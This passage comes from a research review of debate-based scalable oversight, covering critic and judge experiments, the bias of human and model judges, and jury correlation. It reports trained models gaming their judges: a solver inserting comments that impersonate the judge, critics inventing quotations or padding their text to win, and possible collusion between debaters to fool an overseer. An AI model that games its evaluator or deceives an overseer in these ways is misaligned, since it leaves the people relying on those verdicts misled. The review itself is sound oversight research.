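| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions, and wrong approvals are the errors that do the most harm in training. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly approved a solution in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, without rejecting more correct solutions.

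For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge's instructions and strength. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to run its own tests, which sometimes led it to invent faults in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 77.4% after consultancy but barely changed after debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. It fell to 3.3 points when a judge as strong as the debaters used the original prompt. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

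The critic can still be useful, because scalable oversight is for cases where no equally strong judge is available. With either prompt, debate before the smaller judge did slightly better than consultancy before the larger one. Extra text alone did not produce this improvement. When the experimenters gave the judge a second independent consultant instead of a critic, macro-F1 rose by a statistically unreliable 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

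The rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving them out cut the cost of judging a puzzle with the Claude models from about $1.55 to $0.76. In theory, debate gets most of its power from repeated exchanges that narrow a dispute, but here the measured benefit came from one answer and one objection. These tasks may need no more than that, because a single failing input proves a program wrong. The results do not show that rebuttals would be useless in a dispute about a long proof, or when developers use debate for training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

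### Checking the critic or taking its word

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate help.

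In one programming problem, the judge used a critic well. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic objected, the judge worked through the objection and then built a new test with three nodes. The program accepted an impossible total on that test, and the judge rejected it for that reason rather than because the critic had objected.

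In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, but the gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero, though no such rule existed, and approved the program with 99% confidence. No one had blocked the decisive objection or talked the critic out of it, but it failed because the judge did not run one line of code.

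A judge that treats the critic's view as testimony asks who supports the solution, when it should ask whether the solution works. Deutsch and Gerard called this informational influence, and it can be reasonable if the critic is reliable. But if the judge takes the critic's word, the verdict reflects only the critic's opinion, and if the critic has also taken the proposer's word, both depend on the proposer's answer. The gpt-oss judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic to rely on. It checked the solution itself in 67% of correct verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement.

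The importance of checking is less certain than the table suggests. In the three successful pairings, each judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, which would also have happened if the judge had always copied the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so copying would have gained nothing. The critic's advantage, or lack of one, could therefore explain all five results even if the judges checked nothing. The evidence that they did check comes from samples of transcripts labelled by Claude Opus, and no human verified the labels. A test with a much better critic and a credulous judge would separate the effect of checking from that of the critic's advantage.

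With a less reliable critic, we could tell whether a judge checks objections or copies them, because only a judge that checks can reject the false ones.

### Would the debaters do better to cooperate?

Some researchers think that a weak judge should not have to decide between two skilled opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, each model lists the points where the two disagree, assesses whose argument is stronger on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, the judge sees their final positions.

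The case for this rests on a simple comparison. Let *q* be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when one of two models supports it and the other does not. In an adversarial debate the models never agree, so the judge's accuracy is roughly *q*. If they cooperate, it is roughly

P(they agree on the right answer) + *q* × P(they still disagree).

If the judge can only guess, *q* is one half, and cooperation is better when two models that start out disagreeing settle on the right answer more than half the time.

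The experimenters tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two models had disagreed and one was right. They used two small models as judges. The table gives average accuracy over three tests.

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after adversarial debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge after reading two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
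| Judge after cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average. But GPT-4o and Claude helped the judge more when they never interacted, and a supervisor who always accepted the stronger model's first answer would have done better on average than with any of the protocols. Some of cooperation's advantage over debate could therefore have come from the weaker model adopting the stronger model's answer. To test this, the experimenters rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Accuracy across the twelve comparisons then averaged 58.8% with cooperation and 42.4% with debate, so the discussions contained some information about which answer was right.

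The advantage also depended on the judge. The 6.3-point gain for the weakest judge and the losses for stronger ones, mentioned earlier, came from the tests with GPT-4o and Claude. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from opposing arguments, and cooperation left them little to judge. Both pairs of models agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so in practice this was a multi-agent debate between two agents.

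It also had the weakness of multi-agent debate. The published counts of how often each model kept or changed its answer imply these rates of switching to the other model's answer in a turn:

| Model | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up right and wrong answers equally often, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its agreement. Kimi K2 Thinking was much better at yielding only when it was wrong, which helps explain why its pair did so well. There was no self-reflection control, so some of these models may have changed their answers without their partner's influence. Still, an adversarial rule would have kept GPT-4o's correct answers in front of the judge.

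A weak judge can benefit from opposition when the objection is easy to check. One question asked for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. GPT-4o defended the answer 6, and at one point offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Claude pointed this out and showed that (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had chosen 6 when answering alone, but correctly chose 3/7 after the debate.

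### When nobody objects

The experimenters left out questions on which both models begin with the same wrong answer, so these results don't show how either protocol handles them. Suppose two models are both right on 60 questions out of 100, disagree on 20 with one of them right, and give the same wrong answer on the other 20. At the average rates above, cooperation would settle about 12 of the 20 disputed questions correctly and debate about 10. The 20 shared errors would matter far more than this difference, and neither protocol would be likely to catch them, since GPT-4o mini rejected an agreed answer only twice.

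Debaters that choose their own answers may both choose the same wrong one. Each could win by finding a better answer, but that incentive doesn't help if neither knows enough to find it. Adversarial experiments hide this problem when they assign the right answer to one debater. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both sides, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies that the other cannot refute. This balances the debaters' abilities, but it also makes them more likely to share blind spots.

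Elasky and colleagues tested critics that were copies of the proposer and were free to agree with it. The counts of right and wrong approvals imply that these critics approved 22% of wrong solutions with Gemini, 27% with the larger Qwen model, 37% with the smaller one, 51% with Claude Opus and 53% with gpt-oss. The prompt for the programming problems may have encouraged this. It included the instruction to "AGREE if the solution is reasonable" and allowed both models to win together, the kind of shared reward that Irving and his co-authors had warned against.

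In at least 85% of the mistaken approvals that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution within it. This resembles first-speaker bias, since the critic read a finished solution before forming its own view. In one mathematics trial, the proposer wrongly answered 300 to a problem about sharing out sweets, and the critic called the derivation "logically sound" and confirmed the answer. But the critic might have made the same mistakes working alone. To find out, the experimenters would have to ask it to solve each problem before it saw the proposer's solution.

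Fixed opposing roles therefore remove conformity between the debaters and the usual way first-speaker bias arises, though speaking order can still affect the judge. If critics are allowed to agree, the first answer can again influence everyone else. When both sides are the same model, even a sincere opponent may miss the error. The judge can defer to the debaters whether or not critics are allowed to agree. An objection can also be lost if the critic has too little space or cannot say exactly where the flaw is.

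Forcing the critic to disagree would prevent easy approval, but the critic would also have to attack correct solutions. Even critics that were free to agree sometimes attacked correct solutions, in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming cases. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and reported a wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge that does not run the program may find such an objection as convincing as a valid one.

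## Does debate still help once models are trained to win it?

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that followed instructions in a prompt and faced no consequences for losing. The scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed trains debaters by rewarding them for every win. That reward could teach a critic to find more errors, or to win without finding any.

### How a solver learns its judge's mistakes

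RLAIF pushes a model towards whatever its judge grades highly. Suppose a solver gets 70% of problems right, and its judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The solver's average reward is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

If the solver learns enough mathematics to get 72% of its solutions right, its reward rises to 0.73. If it instead learns a way of writing that gets 60% of its wrong solutions approved, its reward rises to 0.81, so training will favour that way of writing.

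Tricks also carry over easily from one problem to the next. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes mostly the same errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, a solver trained alone against the judge began inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During the same training run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

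### Training the solver and critic together

Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic. In each role, it could first reason out of sight of the opponent and the judge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. Alone, it solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems, slightly more than the solver did at the start, but the solver soon overtook it. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where an answer checker replaced the judge.

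The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If the solver would otherwise have won six votes, a critique that changed two of them would raise the critic's reward from 0.25 to 0.5, whether or not the solution was correct.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
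| Judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answers. The two-point gain is less certain than the published statistics imply, because it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the uncertainty.

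After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off without falling under debate. This difference matters more because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer under debate. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge approves *a* correct and *b* wrong solutions, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

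(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)].

If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.58. If the solver learns to get 22 wrong solutions approved, and the judge approves 74 correct ones, the coefficient drops to 0.24, although 77 of the 100 verdicts are still right. Training without a critic produced a steady decline of this kind.

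Some of the stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the delay this explains, though slower training alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

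### The limit on the critic's words

These results depended on a restriction. In preliminary experiments without it, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long messages. This is judge hacking by the critic instead of the solver. Kenton and colleagues report in their own summary of the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that a solver that loses whatever it writes gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

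Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further it went over. Training became stable. At 150 words, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy held steady. They think critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them, at least with current models and protocols.

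The 2018 proposal already had debaters make "short statements up to a limit". But a word limit can also keep a good objection from the judge, because a critic who has found a subtle error may lack the space to explain it. Kenton and colleagues name this as a drawback of their method.

This differs from the production blocking that Diehl and Stroebe found in people, who lost ideas while they waited to speak. The critic waits only for the solver, whose work it has to read anyway. The limit does not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so it can work out an objection in full but may have to leave most of it out. Letting everyone write at once, which helps human groups, would not help here.

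The loss from a length limit depends on the objection. "57 = 3 × 19" fits within any limit, while an error in how three parts of a proof interact may take several hundred words to explain. Under one of its prompts, the critic also had to give a single decisive error and then stop, so it would leave out a second flaw even if there was room.

Nobody has measured this loss. Training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar under all three word limits, so there is no sign that critics with 150 words achieved more than critics with 50. Fifty words may be enough for competition problems, where pointing out one wrong step is usually enough to show that a solution fails. Explaining a flaw in the design of a social science study could take far more, and the experiments do not cover such tasks.

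The critic also had much more trouble learning to convince the judge than learning which solutions were wrong. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic against a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

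### Critics that bluff

A short critique can still be false. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason in private and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critics routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and they easily swayed the judge.

Allowing the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge, which then trained a solver nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained without rebuttals. The solver also began using capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. Rebuttals brought no benefit with the standard judge, much as Elasky and colleagues had found without training.

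Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by another team, in which critics did more damage. Both used mathematics problems, a solver and critic trained by reinforcement learning, and a weaker judge. In the other team's experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, and with the weaker judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions during training. The critics had learned to call any solution hopelessly incomplete, in harsh and emotional terms. When they had two turns, they sometimes called the solution correct in the first and condemned it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply.

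The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

- **Difficulty.** The other team's solver could already solve most of its problems at the start. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions seldom has a true objection to make, so bluffing is often its only way to win. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which both the solver and the critic had more to learn.
- **Length.** The other team capped each response at 768 tokens, which leaves room for several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues' critics had 150 at most.
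- **Models.** Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and updated all of the trained model's parameters.

The critic had the last word in both experiments, so having the last word cannot explain the difference. No one has varied the other factors one at a time, and the other team reported only one run of each protocol.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge approves only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be approved, so training pushes the solver towards correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found something close to this when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

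Kenton and colleagues accept critics that lie, comparing the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case whether or not it is true. Developers deploy only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters to them only through its effect on the solver. But when a person reads a debate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, a successful bluff leads them to the wrong verdict.

### Is it worth training the critic?

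A fixed critic would have less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic that tries harder to win is any more useful, using selection as a substitute for training. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pairing. To imitate a stronger critic, the experimenters drew ten critiques at random and kept the one that gave the solution its lowest score. To imitate a stronger solver, they kept the solution that scored highest against critiques selected this way.

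Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest made the programs less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of unselected ones made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, so in effect a nominal group of critics helped more here than one harsher critic.

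One of the examples suggests why the most damaging critique need not be the best. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on several arms that meet at a centre. For two arms of length one, the submitted formula gave 6. One critic also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic said the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge accepted the second critic's claim even though the critic, while right that the formula failed, had the wrong value.

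Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary experiments, debates with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline, and neither did debates that could end in a draw. Selection is much weaker than training, which may explain the disagreement. Selection picks among solutions to one problem at a time, whereas a solver in training can learn across thousands of problems what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also answered without private reasoning, and the sample was small, so a modest benefit from a stronger critic could have gone undetected.

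Earlier work left some doubt about what exchanging arguments adds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to defend assigned answers about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

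Competition changed how the debaters argued. After training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over much better than the consultants' to a judge not used in their training. But replying to the opponent added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-round debates.

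More elaborate protocols may be harder to train. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two one-billion-parameter models on prover–estimator debate, the protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a gap between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find, and not only to the models' size. But models this small may have been too weak for the protocol.

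### From false agreement to false objection

Training to win makes critics less willing to yield. Early in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic frequently conceded that the solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. This happened even with critics prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which ended up just as adversarial as critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solver. If the reward can override an explicit instruction to agree, it can probably override an unprompted tendency to agree.

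That last step is an inference, because Kenton and colleagues counted how often the critic conceded, not how often it conformed. Many of the early concessions must have been correct, since many of the solutions were correct. We can't tell how many came from deference without knowing the critic's own answer to each problem. They also didn't test whether a model trained this way would stick to its answers in a multi-agent debate, where it isn't rewarded for winning.

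Refusing to concede also makes an objection less informative. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and that an agreeable critic objects to 15 of the 25 wrong ones and 3 of the correct ones. It misses ten errors, but when it objects, the solution is wrong 15 times out of 18, or 83% of the time. A critic that objects to everything misses no errors, but after it objects, the chance of an error is still 25%. The judge learns nothing from the fact that this critic objects, and has to examine the content of the objection. Constant objection may do little harm if the judge checks each one, but a judge that takes the critic's word will reject correct solutions instead of approving wrong ones.

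Two debaters might also stop competing. The Google DeepMind team warns that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that do not collude and train them so that neither gains by colluding. Their experiments tested only a mild version of the danger, in which they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training for reward taught it to ignore the instruction.

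When the correct answers are known, developers can reward agents for being right instead of winning. *Learning from Self-Debate* trained models to solve mathematics problems and to answer again after reading two of their own earlier solutions, which often disagreed. In groups of five agents with ordinary training, debate scored 0.1 points higher than a plain vote for a model with four billion parameters and 0.6 points lower for one with eight billion. After the new training, debate scored higher than the vote by 3.5 and 4.9 points, respectively. The agents had apparently learned to make better use of what they read, although the experiment did not measure how often they wrongly gave in to other agents.

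The reward can also favor useful dissent. In *MADA-RL* (2026), a critic's reward depends on how much more accurate it is than the agents whose answers it has read. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the central term of the reward is twice the difference between the critic's score and the group's average. A correct critic therefore earns 0.4 from this term when 80% of the group is right, and 1.6 when only 20% is. If it joins the wrong majority in the second case, it loses 0.4.

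Both methods need known correct answers, which a supervisor of difficult work lacks. *RLAC* (2025) needs somewhat less: an external validator that can check one requirement at a time. Its critic names a requirement that an answer probably fails, the validator checks it, and the result trains both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. The critic gains nothing from a false objection if the validator can test it, for example by running a program on an input the critic names. But there may be no such test for an objection to the reasoning in a long research report, and the decision then returns to a judge that the critic has learned to persuade.

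## Do judges and juries bring the failures back?

Even if opposed debaters do not conform to each other, a judge still has to decide which of them won. The judge may favour the argument that comes first, or stick to an answer seen before the debate began. If several judges decide together, they can also conform to one another, as agents in a multi-agent debate do. In 2026 experiments with 507 people and with language models, Carro and colleagues measured how a debate changed each judge's verdict, and then how the judges changed one another's.

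### What a debate does for one person

The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false statement. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

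Participants chose a statement, read a debate and then chose again. Each debater defended its statement in three turns of up to 100 words. A second group had consultancy sessions instead of debates. A third group read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a related one.

| Condition | People | Accuracy | Moved from right to wrong | Moved from wrong to right | Average confidence (0–100) |
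|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 12.4% | 20.2% | 53 → 57 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, even after correction for the number of tests. After reading a debate on the true statement, 19 people adopted it and only four gave it up. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. The change on related questions could be due to chance.

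The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. People in the debate condition happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The difference in final accuracy, 57.6% versus 48.8%, could also be due to chance in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, a harder baseline in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

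A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is also a weak safeguard. People who began with a mistaken general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate. Judges' confidence could help a supervisor decide which verdicts to use. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% gave the right verdict, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

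### Judges who have already seen an answer

Carro's participants had general beliefs about the topics but had not seen a model's answer. An overseer has usually seen the answer, because that is what they are checking. This gives the model something like a first speaker's advantage before any debate starts.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied overseers in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read an answer from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time,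 but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One person who had grown more confident in a wrong answer wrote that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", although Option B was correct.

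Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

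A separate group of ten people worked without any AI answer and scored 73%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the answer first did harm overall, but its score suggests that people with 20 minutes to research gained little from starting with a model's answer.

An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to debate. In it, 192 people each answered four questions after questioning GPT-3.5, and half first read the model's arguments for both options. Those who read both sides scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit. Reading both sides did make people move less towards the answer the model gave when asked directly, and they were more accurate on questions where that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but it deserves a proper test because an overseer is most needed when the model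 is wrong. The two arguments did not respond to each other, so the experiment did not test rebuttals.

### Style and order

A debater can also win votes through presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only the debaters' accounts of the story. Each side described the scene, then argued its case, then replied to the other side.

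The experimenters rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics:

- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's attention on information given early
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- technical jargon that adds no reasoning
- extra length

They applied each tactic to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the opposing side in others. Then 369 people each judged one debate, with a $0.50 bonus for naming the culprit.

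On average, using a tactic raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tactics were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant by itself. The interval for anchoring runs from −2.4 to 20.4 points, so the experiment supports an effect of rhetoric in general but does not establish one for anchoring.

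The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Before the study, Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The selected debates may be a better guide to what a trained debater would write, since training also favours whatever moves the judge, as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments showed.

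People who noticed the tactic resisted it more. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using it voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Both groups may have been more careful readers, so the figures do not show that a warning or a checklist would help.

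Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the time whether or not it was right. This could reflect a large first-speaker bias, or the first speakers may have had better material. The results can't separate these explanations, because the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two.

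Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing model judges every debate in both orders. Two small models judged very differently depending on which argument they read first:

| Judge | True statement first | True statement second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.7% | 27.3% |

The debaters wrote at the same time, so the argument listed first had no advantage except its position. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable effect of order. In the sequential debates on moral dilemmas, by contrast, the second debater usually had the advantage.

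Better models are less sensitive to order in other judging tasks too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to pick the better of two responses, then asked again with the order swapped. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% from the stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

### Model judges with beliefs on order

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people were better judges than models under every protocol. The judges in that study could not read the story being debated, but the models that Carro and colleagues used as judges already knew most of the facts. This table shows the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges before and after they read the debates.

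| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

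To study how debate affects a mistaken judge, the experimenters prompted some judges to take the true general view of a topic and others to take the false one. The prompt also told them to revise that view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false view. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all seven sets of panel experiments, where judges also read the debate alone before any discussion. Other models became more accurate after the debate even with the false view. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%.

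A prompted belief differs from one that a judge formed itself. A model that keeps defending the false view may be following its instructions, even though it could have recognised the better argument. These experiments therefore partly measure how well a debate can override a prompt. The same caution applies to all of Carro and colleagues' findings on panels of models, because every panel used prompted beliefs.

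### How many judges are in a jury?

A jury should be more accurate than one judge, for the same reason that a vote among several agents beats one agent. In the human experiments, voting gave the highest accuracy of any method. Carro and colleagues formed the juries after collecting the data, by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The jurors never met as a group. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from before to after the debate are statistically significant.

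Most of this improvement came from the debate itself. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual verdicts were right after the debate. If three such people made their errors independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a plain majority, so its advantage could easily be luck.

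Copies of a model do not make their errors independently. Let *r* be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are always wrong on the same questions. The average of *n* independent scores, each with variance *v*, has variance *v*/*n*. If the scores are correlated, the variance is

*v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

A jury of *n* correlated judges is therefore only as steady as a smaller number of independent ones:

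effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For seven judges with *r* = 0.7, the effective number is 7/5.2, or about 1.3. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.4 here.

Yang and colleagues measured these correlations by sampling the same judge several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Seven Qwen3 judges would therefore count as at most about 1.05 independent judges, and seven MiniMax judges as about 1.4. Consistent with this, voting raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only slightly, from 46.3% with one sample to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

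The effective number measures how much an average score varies, not how often a majority vote is right. To predict the latter, Yang and colleagues assumed that a judge's chance of being right varies from question to question, and set the spread of those chances to match the measured correlation. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of seven would be right 96.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but their method predicts 80.7% if the correlation is 0.7. The extra judges add little because all seven tend to be wrong on hard questions, and a single judge would be enough on easy ones. On LLMBar, the method's predictions typically differed from the jury's actual accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a calculation that assumed independence.

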